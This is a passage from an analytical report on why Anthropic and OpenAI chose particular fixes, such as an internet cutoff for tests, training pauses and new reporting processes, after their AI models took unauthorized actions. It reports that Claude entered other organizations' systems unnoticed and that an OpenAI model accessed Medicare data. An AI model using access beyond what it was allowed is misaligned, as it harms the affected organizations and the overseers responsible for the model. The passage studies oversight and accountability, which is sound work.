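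The cutoff also caused relatively little disruption because it applied only to tests, although Anthropic could no longer grade its models on live websites. The company that sells the email assistant couldn't do the same without destroying its product. Laboratories may therefore choose architectural fixes more readily for their tests than for products, whatever label they use.

### Whether public pressure explains it better

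Pressure explains quite well why the companies started looking. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted its July review, and OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review that followed the same incident. The organizations whose systems Claude had entered had not noticed, so they could not have complained. Without the incident, both companies might have taken much longer to find these cases.

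Public pressure is a weaker explanation for which repairs the companies chose. Criticism gives a company a reason to do something visible, but isolation, new instructions and more training could all have served that purpose. Pressure better explains the broadest measures, such as pausing, because a pause gives a company time whatever the fault and doesn't require a diagnosis. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that both companies were slowing some releases or pausing some training, and had joined in a letter about the pace of AI development.

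The order of events doesn't show whether criticism over the police tip prompted Anthropic's internet cutoff. Anthropic announced the cutoff on October 9, the same day the police department published its own statement calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The company had found the tip itself and notified the agencies before publishing, so it may have heard private complaints before it decided on the cutoff.

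Pressure played a clearer role in the Medicare case, but mainly in how OpenAI communicated. OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its findings sooner, which was exactly what Australian ministers were criticizing. Its new internal reporting process came about a week before Albanese spoke publicly on September 24, so his criticism can't have prompted it, though OpenAI had already told his government about the breach.

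METR may be able to resolve some of this for Anthropic's security exercises. Its agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. It could ask when staff first called the incidents an operational failure, who proposed each fix, and which fixes were already planned.
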